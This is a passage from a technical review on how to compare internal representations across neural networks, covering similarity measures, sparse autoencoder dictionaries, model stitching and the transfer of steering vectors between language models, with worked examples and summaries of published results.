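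Splitting a feature also lowers its match scores. If one dictionary has a single entry for praise and the other splits it into two parts of equal energy (average squared activation), the activation similarity with each part is $\sqrt{1/2}$, about 0.71. With four equal parts, it is 0.5. A search for the single best match would find only a weak one, although the other dictionary contains the whole feature.

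### A high score with a missing concept

Suppose A's activations have three independent coordinates: topic with variance 9, sentiment with variance 4 and grammatical tense with variance 1. B has the same topic and sentiment coordinates, but its third coordinate records British or American spelling, also with variance 1. Nothing in B depends on tense. With a large sample of paired texts, the linear CKA between them is

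$$\frac{9^2 + 4^2}{9^2 + 4^2 + 1^2} = \frac{97}{98} \approx 0.99$$

Tense accounts for 7 per cent of model A's variance but only 1 per cent of the CKA score, because CKA squares the variances. If the coordinates are Gaussian, the inner-product version of the Gromov-Wasserstein cost is zero, because the two models' spectra are equal. Yet a probe for tense in model B could do no better than chance. The Procrustes map sends A's tense vector to B's spelling direction, the only one left, with an arbitrary sign.

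A researcher with paired inputs can avoid this by scoring one concept at a time. Let $v$ be A's direction of length one for the concept, and let $a$ and $b$ be the two models' activations for the same text. The share of A's variation along $v$ that a linear function of B's activations can recover is

$$R^2(v) = 1 - \frac{\min_{u,c}\, \mathbb{E}\big[(v^{\top}a - u^{\top}b - c)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(v^{\top}a)}$$

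In the example, $R^2$ is 1 for topic and sentiment and 0 for tense. A high value shows that the information can be read linearly from B. The fitted $u$ is a probe, though, and may not be the best vector for steering.

### Matching dictionaries after training

Sparse autoencoders allow a broader test because nobody has to choose the concepts beforehand. In an early large comparison, *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) ran the same text through two models with the same tokenizer. For each entry in one model's autoencoder dictionary, they found the entry in the other's whose activations correlated with it most. They discarded pairs that responded to punctuation or blank space, pairs without a common keyword among their top five tokens, and pairs in which several entries had the same partner. About 20 per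 cent of the pairs typically remained.

Lan and colleagues compared the directions of the remaining entries using RSA and singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). SVCCA reduces each set of directions to its main dimensions, finds the linear combinations that correlate most between the two sets, and averages those correlations. SVCCA was 0.70 and RSA was 0.195 between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.009 and 0.0004 for random pairings.

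SVCCA and RSA give different scores because only SVCCA ignores unequal stretching within the dimensions it keeps. The paired entries fit each other fairly well after a general linear map, but the distances between entries in one model agree only weakly with the corresponding distances in the other. The Gromov-Wasserstein cost also depends on distances, so the lower RSA score is more relevant here.

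Some groups of concepts matched better than others. In two Pythia models, 24 pairs of entries for emotions had an SVCCA of 0.83, against 0.15 when shuffled. In Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, 21 pairs for countries had an SVCCA of 0.39, against 0.17 when shuffled, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.07$).

These results cover only the one-fifth of pairs that survived the filters. The other pairs are hard to interpret because one model might lack a feature, or that model's autoencoder might have split it differently. When Lan and colleagues trained two sets of autoencoders on the same Pythia-70m model, changing only the random seed, the average score for matching layers was 0.376 instead of 1. They had trained these autoencoders on relatively little text, which probably made the mismatch worse.

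They also compared autoencoders for the trained Pythia-70m with those for a copy with random weights. The scores were very low and only 1 per cent of pairs passed the filters, so the matches don't seem to come from the text alone. The 1 per cent figure is less striking given that comparisons between trained models, using similarly trained autoencoders, kept only 2 to 4 per cent.

### Agreement up to a rotation

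In the forum post *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann (2026) argues that separately trained models learn the same features in randomly rotated coordinates. McCann took nine Pythia-70m models trained from different seeds and applied a sparse autoencoder from one to the activations of the others. McCann scored the reconstructions by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average activation. The scores were negative from the second block onwards. They rose to between 0.85 and 0.99, without retraining, after McCann rotated the activations with a Procrustes map fitted to paired inputs.

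The rotations looked random. In 512 dimensions, the expected distance between a random rotation matrix and the identity matrix is about $\sqrt{2 \times 512} = 32$, and McCann's average distance was 31.99. This is plausible because ordinary training doesn't tie a seed to a particular set of coordinates.

The recovery is weaker evidence of shared features than it appears. McCann's baseline, random Gaussian noise with matching mean and covariance, gave an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. A rotation that only lines up the main axes of two point clouds could therefore produce much of the recovery without matching any individual feature. A stricter test would check whether the same dictionary entries are active on the same tokens after the rotation.

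The high similarity of the Pythia dictionaries before any rotation is also hard to reconcile with the random rotation. Their best matches had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. If a random rotation separated two dictionaries of 16,384 directions in 512 dimensions, the best match for a given direction would typically have a cosine below 0.2. The autoencoders may have started from the same random values and kept much of them, which could explain the high cosines. *Aligned Training* (2026) gives shared initialisation as the reason for the reported stability of archetypal autoencoders, a variant meant to give more consistent dictionaries.

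McCann compared only models of the same design with each other, either copies of Pythia-70m or copies of a toy network with 104,000 parameters. The post also recommends rotating steering vectors, but lists the expected improvement as a prediction.

### Training one dictionary for several models

Matching separate dictionaries mixes differences between the models with arbitrary differences between the autoencoders. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by training one dictionary for four small language models from different families (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3). Since these models split text into different tokens, the researchers cut it into short stretches whose boundaries all four tokenizers share, and recorded each model's activation at the end of every stretch.

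Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four use the same 32,768 numbered entries, with 128 active at a time. Each model's code is trained to reconstruct the other models' activations as well as its own. In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model selects the active entries for all four, so that the dictionary also works with one model alone. The models share a list of features, but each feature has a separate direction in each model.

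The shared dictionary retained 96.6 per cent of the variance explained by separate dictionaries. When entries were selected independently for each model, an average of 59 of 128 were the same across all four models, compared with about 3 expected by chance. The median correlation between an entry's activations in two models was 0.79. When dictionaries were trained separately and each entry was paired with its best match in another model, the correlation was only 0.45. Even two dictionaries trained on the same Qwen3 model from different seeds reached only 0.77, so a match well below 1 doesn't necessarily mean the models differ.

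Ognev and colleagues also compared the shared code with a linear map fitted between the models' raw activations. On average, the linear map explained 0.610 of the variance in the target model's activations, and the shared code explained 0.726. The shared code did better on all 12 ordered pairs of models. This suggests that breaking activations into sparse features reveals some common structure that a single linear map between raw activations misses.

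However, the comparison slightly favours the shared code because it sets each reconstruction's scale using the size of the target model's own code for that token, which would be unavailable in a real transfer. In an earlier, smaller experiment, using a fixed scale for each model instead lowered the average from 0.602 to 0.545. A similar drop here would remove about half of the code's advantage over the linear map.

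The training objective also creates some of the agreement. Removing the requirement to reconstruct other models' activations reduced the cross-model explained variance in the smaller experiment from 0.602 to 0.042. The main result therefore shows that one dictionary can describe all four models, but not that autoencoders trained separately on each model would learn the same dictionary.

Adding a new model is a harder test, because the existing dictionary can't adjust to it. Ognev and colleagues trained a dictionary without one of the four models, froze it, and then trained only an encoder and a decoder for the missing model. This reached about 98 per cent of the explained variance of a dictionary made for that model alone. In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) used adapters to map four models into a common space, then trained a single dictionary on that space. Two models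 shared about 24 of their 32 active entries on the same input, and the overlap was just as large for a fifth model added after the dictionary was trained.

The shared entries were less similar across models in their geometry than in their activations. For the entries that all four SharedSAE models used, RSA between the models' directions was only 0.31, compared with 0.00 for shuffled pairs. Two models can apparently share many features while arranging the corresponding directions rather differently. A distance-based measure may therefore underestimate how many features they share, and it can also fail to detect that a feature is missing.

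### Shared and model-specific parts

A steering vector is usually a difference between two average activations, so it matters whether such differences agree between models. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, tested this with 25 vision models and 19 language models. They reduced each pair of models to a common number of dimensions and whitened the activations, which means rescaling them to have equal variance in every direction. They fitted a Procrustes map on some inputs and computed two cosines on the others:

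$$\cos(a_i,\, b_i) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \cos(a_i - a_j,\; b_i - b_j)$$

The left cosine compares the position of input $i$ in the two models, and the right cosine compares the step from input $j$ to input $i$. For concepts such as "dog" and "cat", each represented by an average over its members, the mean cosine between two language models was 0.36 for positions and 0.91 for steps. Between vision and language models, it was 0.25 for positions and 0.49 for steps. For untrained networks, the cosine for steps was near zero.

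Much of the gap between positions and steps probably comes from the models' average activations. Shang and colleagues added each model's mean back before comparing positions, and a mean cancels out of any difference. If $x$ and $y$ are the centred activations of two models, then for independently drawn inputs

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(x_i - x_j)^{\top}(y_i - y_j)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x^{\top}y]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert y\rVert^2}}$$

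so centring would make the two kinds of agreement about equal. The 0.91 is still good evidence of shared directions. Because of the whitening, it can't come from one or two dominant directions alone, as a high CKA can. Whitening also means that the complete map between the original activations involves stretching as well as rotation.

Shang and colleagues then separated the directions along which the aligned models vary together from those along which they do not. They interpret the unshared directions as containing specialised abilities, such as the fine visual detail in the vision model DINO.

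A similar split appears in the models' outputs. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) measured the distances between each model's next-token probability distributions for a common set of texts. Picozzi averaged the ranked distances across models to get a consensus, and treated each model's deviation from it as a residual. A probe trained on one model to distinguish eight semantic categories was right 66 per cent of the time on other models, compared with 72 per cent on the original and 12.5 per cent by chance. Accuracy was 70 per cent using only the consensus, but transfer through the residual was below chance.

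The below-chance result may partly follow from the way the split works. Deviations from an average add up to zero across the models, so if $M$ models have residuals of equal size, the average correlation between two of them is

$$-\frac{1}{M-1}$$

With ten models that is −0.11, so the residual could point slightly the wrong way even if the models' peculiarities were unrelated. Either way, it gives no basis for transferring a probe.

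Models' activations may be less similar than their outputs. Across ten models, the rank correlation between distance tables averaged 0.88 for output distributions but 0.62 for middle-layer activations, where researchers usually apply steering vectors.

### Common and rare features

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* proposes a statistical model of why some structure is shared and some is not. It writes a model's representation of an input $X$ as

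$$f(X) = A\,\big(Z(X) \odot M(X)\big) + \eta$$

The signal $Z(X)$ is a list of zeros and ones recording which attributes the input has, and it is the same for every model. $M(X)$ lists how strongly a particular model weights each attribute, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The columns of $A$ are that model's directions for the attributes. Differences in $M$ and $A$ are the models' biases, and $\eta$ is noise from limited training data.

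If the directions are nearly perpendicular and the noise is small, inputs that share many attributes lie close together in every model, but the exact distances still depend on $M$ and $A$. This would explain why Gröger and colleagues found shared neighbours without shared distances. A high Gromov-Wasserstein cost may therefore come from different weights on the same attributes.

The paper offers two kinds of evidence for the account. Sparse codes extracted from vision and language models were often more alike than the original activations. Representations of single English words also matched more closely across language models and text embedding models for frequent words than for rare ones. This is consistent with noise proportional to one over the square root of frequency, which would give a word 100 times rarer ten times as much noise.

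Frequency matters within a single model too. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same GPT-2 layer from different seeds. They counted a dictionary entry as reappearing if another autoencoder's dictionary had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average entry reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other dictionaries. Many entries reappeared in nearly all of them, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

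The unstable entries were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, against 0.44 per cent for the stable ones. They mostly responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, while stable entries more often responded to phrases and broader meanings. Removing unstable entries damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many. As a group, though, the unstable entries spanned similar regions of activation space in every dictionary, so the autoencoders seem to have divided the same region into different entries.

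An analysis can give consistent results even when the dictionary it uses changes from seed to seed. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks trained to solve physics equations. Its dictionaries from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35 after matching, but its analysis of where causal effects were concentrated gave consistent results across separately trained networks.

The features that models most plausibly share are broad ones that are common in the training text, such as emotions and calendar terms. There is some direct evidence for sentiment. Ognev and colleagues searched their shared dictionary for 13 families of concepts and required an entry to respond to the concept in all four models. Most candidates failed, but those that passed included entries for both the positive and the negative end of an evaluative scale.

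Features for rare names, unusual dialects and specialised skills are less likely to be shared. A whole-cloud score would barely change if one of them were missing. To find out whether B has such a feature, a researcher would need paired texts in which that property varies, and a separate $R^2$ for the feature's direction.

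## Why identical activations can do different work

Two models can share every feature and still respond differently to the same steering vector, because the vector affects the output only through later layers. Suppose models A and B place each review at the same point in a plane, with sentiment on the first axis and formality on the second. A's output rates how formal the review is, and B's rates how positive it is:

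$$T_A(h) = h_2, \qquad T_B(h) = h_1$$

The two models' activation clouds are identical, so CKA is 1, the Gromov-Wasserstein cost is 0 and the Procrustes map leaves every vector unchanged. A probe for either property works equally well in both models. But adding $\alpha v$ with $v = (0, 1)$ to an activation raises A's rating by $\alpha$ and does not change B's.

A researcher would notice that these two models do different jobs. The difference is harder to detect if positive reviews are always formal and negative ones always informal, to the same degree, so that every activation has $h_1 = h_2$. Both models then agree on the rating of each review. Their activations and outputs on these reviews don't distinguish them, yet $v$ still changes only A's rating. It moves the activation off the line $h_1 = h_2$, where all the reviews lie, into a region where neither the activations nor the outputs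 were compared.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show how general this is. They derived every optimal solution for a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, $h = W_1x$ with output $W_2h$. Part of the readout $W_2$ is arbitrary:

$$W_2 = W_{\text{fitted}} + \Gamma\,(I - HH^{+})$$

The columns of $H$ are the hidden activations for the training inputs, $HH^{+}$ projects onto their span, and $\Gamma$ can be any matrix. Training therefore doesn't determine how the output responds to directions orthogonal to that span. In the diagonal example, $W_{\text{fitted}}$ is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, and A adds $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ to it while B adds $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$.

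### The same behaviour with different distances

The opposite can also happen, as in the earlier example where B stretches A's formality axis tenfold and its next layer undoes the stretch. If $S$ is the stretch, B's activation is $Sh$ and its later layers compute $T_B(h) = T_A(S^{-1}h)$, so

$$T_B\big(S(h + \alpha v)\big) = T_A(h + \alpha v)$$

The vector $Sv$ has exactly the same effect in B as $v$ has in A, at every strength. Yet for the four reviews at $(\pm1, \pm1)$, CKA is 0.71 and the Gromov-Wasserstein cost, with each distance table divided by its mean, is about 0.22. That is over 400 times the cost of randomly matching two unrelated random clouds in 2,048 dimensions. A low cost is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for an intervention to transfer.

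Transfer here depends on using the right map. The Procrustes map for these four reviews is the identity, so it leaves A's formality vector $(0, 1)$ unchanged, and that vector has only a tenth of the intended effect in B. A vector for "more positive and more formal", $(1, 1)$, should become $(1, 10)$. The Procrustes map leaves it unchanged too, which makes B's text more positive but hardly more formal. A general linear map fitted to paired reviews would recover the tenfold stretch along the formality axis.

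In a more extreme example, Braun and colleagues took a network that links items to their positions in a hierarchy and chose weights that arranged the items' hidden activations in the shape of an elephant. The network still solved the task perfectly.

They also found conditions that remove this freedom. Among all optimal solutions, those with the smallest total squared weights have the same activations up to a rotation or reflection, and the readout rotates with them. If $Q$ carries A's activations onto B's, then $W_B = W_AQ^{\top}$, and so

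$$W_B(Qv) = W_Av$$

Here a vector carried over by the Procrustes map has the same effect in both models. In the diagonal example, both readouts would have to point along the diagonal, so $(0, 1)$ would change both ratings equally. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, pushes networks towards such solutions but doesn't guarantee them. Braun and colleagues found that robustness to noise in the weights also restricts the activations, while robustness to noisy inputs and good generalisation do not. Their simulations with nonlinear networks followed the same pattern.

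### What normalisation layers rule out

The stretch example needs a next layer that can undo the stretch, and most language models don't have one. They normalise each activation before a layer reads it. A common form, RMSNorm, rescales every activation to the same length:

$$n(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates. Murphy and Brostow prove that this rules out almost every change of coordinates. If a matrix $M$ changes the activations and the next layer is to compensate, some fixed matrix $L$ must satisfy $n(Mh) = L\,n(h)$ for every $h$. Writing this out gives

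$$M^{-1}L\,h = \frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\lVert Mh\rVert}\,h$$

So $M^{-1}L$ only rescales each vector. A linear map that only rescales vectors must rescale them all by the same factor. $M$ therefore changes all lengths by the same factor, which makes it a rotation or reflection with uniform scaling.

RMSNorm leaves $(1, 1)$ unchanged. The tenfold stretch moves that point to $(1, 10)$, which RMSNorm shortens to about $(0.14, 1.41)$, and dividing the second coordinate by ten to undo the stretch gives $(0.14, 0.14)$. The point $(1, 0)$ becomes $(1.41, 0)$ with or without the stretch. The first point ends up at a seventh of its proper size while the second is unaffected, so no single linear layer can correct both.

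LayerNorm, an older form of normalisation, first subtracts the average of the coordinates. It therefore also allows adding the same number to every coordinate, since the subtraction removes it. ReLU sets negative values to zero. In the convolutional network that Murphy and Brostow studied, it allows the channels to be reordered and each one to be multiplied by any positive number. The stretch example therefore works in that network but not in a language model with RMSNorm.

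This is a serious reply to the claim that distances are arbitrary. In a model with RMSNorm, the next layer cannot compensate for a change in the angle between the sentiment and formality directions. But function only partly fixes the angles, because the proof requires the two versions to agree on every possible activation. The four reviews at $(\pm1, \pm1)$ all have the same length before and after the stretch, so a next layer could compensate for those four alone. The two versions would produce different outputs once a steering vector moved a review to $(1, 0)$.

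The main limit is that normalisation constrains one model at a time. Under it, A can't be rewritten with different angles, but B is a separately trained model, not a rewriting of A. Sentiment and formality could be perpendicular in A and 60 degrees apart in B, with each angle fixed by that model's own function. Murphy and Brostow acknowledge this. They also replaced LayerNorm in a small vision model with Dynamic Tanh, which squashes each coordinate separately, and rotations still did as well relative to the best linear map as they had with LayerNorm. This check is modest because Dynamic Tanh also rules out most changes of coordinates, but the point about separately trained models doesn't depend on it.

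Murphy and Brostow conjecture that the Platonic Representation Hypothesis explains the similarity. If so, the similarity comes from the data, and normalisation only makes measuring it meaningful.

### Models with nearly the same outputs

One might hope that two models with nearly the same outputs must have similar activations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied this for the final layer, where a model scores each label or next word $y$ by an inner product:

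$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^{\top}g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)^{\top}g(y')\big)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the activation and $g(y)$ is a vector for the label. By an earlier theorem, if two models give exactly the same probabilities and their vectors span the whole space, an invertible linear map relates their activations. Nielsen and colleagues prove that nearly equal probabilities don't guarantee such a map when the difference is measured by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

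Their proof places the labels around a circle, with each input's activation near the vector for its label. A second model has the labels in a different order, and each cluster of activations moves with its label. Lengthening the label vectors makes both models more certain of the same answers. In a simulation, lengthening them from 3 to 18 cut the KL divergence between the models' outputs from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average canonical correlation between their activations, which is 1 when activations are linearly related, never rose above 0.001. The models disagree on labels to which both assign low probability, and KL divergence gives those labels little weight.

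The improbable labels matter because steering can make them probable. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional final activations on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one model, the truck cluster lay between automobile and ship, and in another it lay between automobile and horse. A vector that moved truck activations away from the automobile cluster would probably change the predicted label to ship in the first model and to horse in the second.

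These two classifiers are weaker evidence than the theorem. Their KL divergence was about 1.1, which isn't small, and their test losses were about 1.2, compared with 2.3 for guessing evenly among ten classes. Two dimensions also force ten clusters into a crowded ring. On synthetic data, wider networks had more similar activations. Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance that accounts for the log-probabilities of improbable labels, and they prove that a small value does bound the dissimilarity. The CIFAR-10 models were too far apart for this bound to be informative. None of the results cover middle layers, where researchers usually steer.

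### Which changes the older measures noticed

In 2021, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt proposed in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that a good similarity measure should react to changes that affect function and ignore changes that don't. They deleted principal components, the main directions of variation, from BERT's last-layer activations, starting with the smallest. They counted a change as detectable once the damaged and original activations scored as less similar than two BERT models trained from different random seeds typically do.

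| Measure | Share of components deleted before the change is detectable | Accuracy of a sentiment probe by then (80% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing by the time CKA detected the damage. This fits the earlier finding that CKA depends mostly on a few dominant directions. PWCCA, a weighted average of canonical correlations, detected the damage soonest but failed the opposite test. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one BERT was more similar to every other layer of that BERT than to layer 7 of another.

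Ding and colleagues then checked whether the measures tracked differences in probe accuracy and in performance on unfamiliar data across many models. Procrustes distance did so most consistently. On one set of models, no measure predicted performance on unfamiliar data better than chance. They did not test Gromov-Wasserstein cost, and their tests of function did not involve steering.

*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) makes a related argument about comparisons between models and brains: RSA, CKA and decoding accuracy show what a population of neurons does collectively, but not how individual neurons contribute. It recommends also applying Gromov-Wasserstein measures to the neurons, treating each neuron as a point positioned by its response profile. This could reveal differences that a comparison of inputs misses. But this comparison still uses only activations, and the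 paper does not claim that it identifies causal circuits. In the models that rate formality and sentiment from the same cloud, the neurons respond identically, so the neuron-level cost would also be zero.

### Stitching and its two objectives

Stitching brings the later layers into the comparison by passing A's activation $R_A(x)$ through a fitted map $S$ into B's later layers $T_B$. Both halves stay frozen and only $S$ is trained, usually as a linear map plus an offset. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, compare two ways to fit it. Direct matching brings the translated activations as close as possible to B's own:

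$$\min_S\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert S(R_A(x)) - R_B(x)\big\rVert$$

Task loss matching ignores B's activations and minimises the errors of the stitched network on the correct labels $y$:

$$\min_S\; \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(T_B(S(R_A(x))),\, y\big)$$

The usual score is the accuracy of the stitched network divided by B's own accuracy. It is meant to test whether B can use A's activations, but fitting the map $S$ to the task gives it too much freedom. Suppose $T_B$ classifies a review as positive whenever its first coordinate is above zero. The map could send every positive review to $(100, 0)$ and every negative one to $(-100, 0)$. The stitched network would be perfectly accurate, even though B never produces such activations and the map has discarded all information about formality.

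Balogh and Jelasity tested whether this matters in practice with ten ResNet-18 and ten small vision transformer classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. For every layer, they checked which layer scored as most similar to it. The best match should be the layer itself within a single network, and the layer at the same position in another network of the same design.

| Measure | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Two networks, ResNet | Two networks, transformer |
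|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Procrustes distance | 100% | 100% | 19% | 18% |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Task loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |

With task loss matching, many layers scored as more similar to some other layer than to themselves. Training started from the direct-matching map, which didn't have this problem, so fitting to the task introduced it. Balogh and Jelasity argue that the map produces activations that happen to trigger the right answers but are unlike any the receiving layers normally get. To study this, they trained a separate detector of unusual activations for each layer. High accuracy after task loss matching is therefore poor evidence that two models represent inputs alike.

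Direct matching can be too strict because it penalises every difference between activations equally, including differences that the later layers ignore. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) propose an intermediate objective that also compares activations in the layers after the stitch, up to the second-to-last.

Smith and colleagues reported in 2025 that networks relying on different cues could still be stitched together. Suppose every training review states a star rating, and model A infers sentiment from the rating while model B infers it from the adjectives. The two cues always agree on these reviews, so a stitch works well, but its success would not reveal that the models disagree about a five-star review full of complaints.

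Athanasiadis and colleagues test for this by adjusting random noise until A's activation at the stitch is almost the same as for a real photograph. They fit the map on these artificial images, using B's responses to them as the target, and then test the stitched network on real photographs. If the differences between an artificial image and its photograph don't affect B either, B responds to the image as it would to the photograph, and the map works. But if B relies on something that doesn't affect A's activation, its responses differ and the map is wrong.

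This version of stitching gave more plausible results for networks trained on different cues. It also showed that networks trained to resist adversarial images are less similar to ordinary ones than earlier stitching work had suggested. The experiments used ResNet-18 image classifiers. The method would be harder to apply to text, because words can't be adjusted by tiny amounts as pixels can.

### Usable information and what stitching leaves out

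Usable information is the part of the information in an activation that a given family of predictors can extract. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that the loss of the best stitched network exceeds B's by the amount of usable information about the task that B's activations have and A's lack.

A researcher has to stitch in both directions, because a model that represents sentiment and formality can supply the features needed by a model that represents only sentiment, but not the reverse. Almudévar and Ortega therefore take the lower of the two scores. The result also depends on which maps the researcher allows. The stretched model is equivalent to the original if any linear map is allowed, but not if only rotations are.

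Almudévar and Ortega also conclude that representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity. This is compatible with the example of the two ratings because they define two activations as functionally similar if ideal output layers could extract the same information about the task from both. The formality model and the sentiment model meet this condition because their activations are identical. But their actual output layers use different parts of that information, and steering depends on the actual layers. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that kernel alignment, the quantity behind CKA, can bound the error after stitching, but a small stitching error doesn't guarantee that a steering vector transfers.

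These two models pass stitching in both directions. Joining A's front to B's later layers gives a network identical to B, and joining B's front to A's later layers gives one identical to A. They also pass the invariance-aware version if their front halves are the same. Stitching replaces the entire activation, so it doesn't test what happens when one feature changes and the rest stay fixed.

### Swapping part of an activation

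Researchers can test this by swapping only part of an activation. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, learns a rotation $Q$ for each model that gathers the information relevant to behaviour into a few coordinates. A mask $D$ selects those coordinates. The method then replaces them in B's activation with the corresponding ones from A and rotates back:

$$h_B' = Q_B^{-1}\big[(I - D)\,Q_B h_B + D\,Q_A h_A\big]$$

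B continues from $h_B'$, and the score is how often its behavior matches what would be expected if only the swapped information had changed. Grant trains the rotations on swaps in both directions between the models and on swaps within each model, which makes the rotations less likely to rely on irrelevant coordinates. Grant reports the score for the worst direction.

Grant used counting tasks, in which a network reads some number of items and must then produce the same number of response tokens. One comparison was between a GRU, a recurrent network that carries a running state from token to token, and a small transformer. Their hidden states were considerably similar according to CKA and RSA, but swapping activations between the two networks worked poorly. This is because, as earlier work showed, the GRU stores the count in its state, while the transformer recounts the items at every step.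 Changing the transformer's hidden state at one step therefore doesn't change the count it uses later.

The measures also disagreed in the other direction for the input layers of two GRUs trained from different seeds, where RSA was low although swaps worked well. The low score came partly from using rank correlation, since switching to Pearson correlation raised the score to near its maximum.

Swapping was also stricter than stitching. Between GRUs, a stitching map with two dimensions gave nearly perfect behaviour, while the swaps needed about four. Grant explains that a stitch needs only one working activation for each behaviour and does not have to match the normal variation in the receiving model. A stitch can also use information in A that has no effect on A's own output.

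Most tests of the method have used small networks and simple tasks, usually with two seeds per task. One larger test used versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fine-tuned to be toxic or non-toxic. Swaps between toxic models worked better than swaps between toxic and non-toxic ones. Grant warns that the rotations may not remove all irrelevant activity. The method also requires access to both models' behaviour and a training run for the rotations, so it can't provide the quick check that similarity scores are meant to provide.

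### Steering each model with its own vectors

A more direct test of the fifth step is to steer two models separately towards the same concept and compare all the effects. Steering towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely, and the side effects should be similar in models that use the direction in the same way. Murphy and Brostow did this with 17 language models and 300 words, using each model's own vector for each word. They measured how the probabilities of about 2,200 other words changed, then removed the average effects of each steering vector and each word.

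Across 115 pairs of models from different families, the rank correlation between side effects was 0.62 to 0.68 for vectors built from average activations. It was 0.44 to 0.51 for vectors from the Jacobian lens, which finds the direction at a layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce a given word. Shuffling the words gave far lower correlations. Later layers in different language models therefore process the same concepts in partly similar ways, at least for single common words.

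The agreement doesn't extend to the vision models DINOv2 and DINOv3, whose activations align with those of other models but whose output-controlling directions do not. These directions scored 0.140 on nearest-neighbour overlap, below the 0.174 that Murphy and Brostow obtained with randomly re-initialised layers. DINO models have no labelled output, so they had to add a linear classifier, and the result may depend on it.

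## What happens when interventions are moved between models

The last step of the inference can be tested by building a vector in model A, applying a map to it and adding the result to model B's activations. Several groups have done this, mostly with vectors for single words, response languages or simple behaviours.

### The transfer procedure

To move a sentiment vector, a researcher first picks a layer in each model. Murphy and Brostow mostly used layers at the same fixed relative depth in both models, such as 53 or 87 per cent. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fixed a layer in the smaller model and chose the layer in the larger model with the highest SVCCA similarity to it. Other methods learn from data which layers correspond.

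The researcher then runs both models on the same texts, records the paired activations $a_i$ and $b_i$, and fits a map. Ridge regression, a form of least squares, allows any linear map but penalises large entries so that the map doesn't fit noise:

$$\min_{W,\,c}\; \sum_i \lVert W a_i + c - b_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_F^2$$

The alternative is a Procrustes map, which can only rotate and reflect. With centred activations and a very large $\lambda$, $W$ becomes a small multiple of the cross-covariance between the models, and the Procrustes map is the orthogonal part of that same matrix.

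The offset $c$ helps to predict activations, but it drops out when a steering vector $v$ is carried across, because $v$ is a difference between two activations:

$$\big(W(a + \alpha v) + c\big) - \big(Wa + c\big) = \alpha W v$$

Moving a probe from model A to model B requires a map in the opposite direction, from B's activations to A's. If $V$ is this map and $w$ is A's probe, then applying $w$ to a mapped activation $b$ of B gives $w^{\top}(Vb) = (V^{\top}w)^{\top}b$, so the probe for B is $V^{\top}w$.

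The length of $Wv$ is a poor guide to how hard to push. The penalty shrinks $W$, and B's activations may be much longer or shorter than A's. Researchers therefore often rescale the vector to length one and multiply it by $r$, the typical size of B's activations:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\, r\, \frac{Wv}{\lVert Wv\rVert}$$

They can choose the strength $\alpha$ on examples that they keep out of the final test. If $E$ measures the effect, such as the share of completions that are positive, and $v_B$ is a vector built in B itself, the transferred share of the native effect is

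$$\frac{E(Wv) - E(0)}{E(v_B) - E(0)}$$

Suppose 40 per cent of B's completions are positive without steering, 80 per cent with B's own vector and 70 per cent with the transferred one. The transferred vector then has three quarters of the effect of B's own vector.

Two controls test whether the map is responsible for the effect. The first uses a random vector of the same length to show the effect of a perturbation of that size. The second uses a map fitted on shuffled pairs. It is usually stricter, because the shuffled map sends $v$ to a direction along which B's activations vary, whereas a random vector in thousands of dimensions mostly points where they hardly vary. If the shuffled map also gave 70 per cent positive completions, knowing the correct pairs would have contributed nothing.

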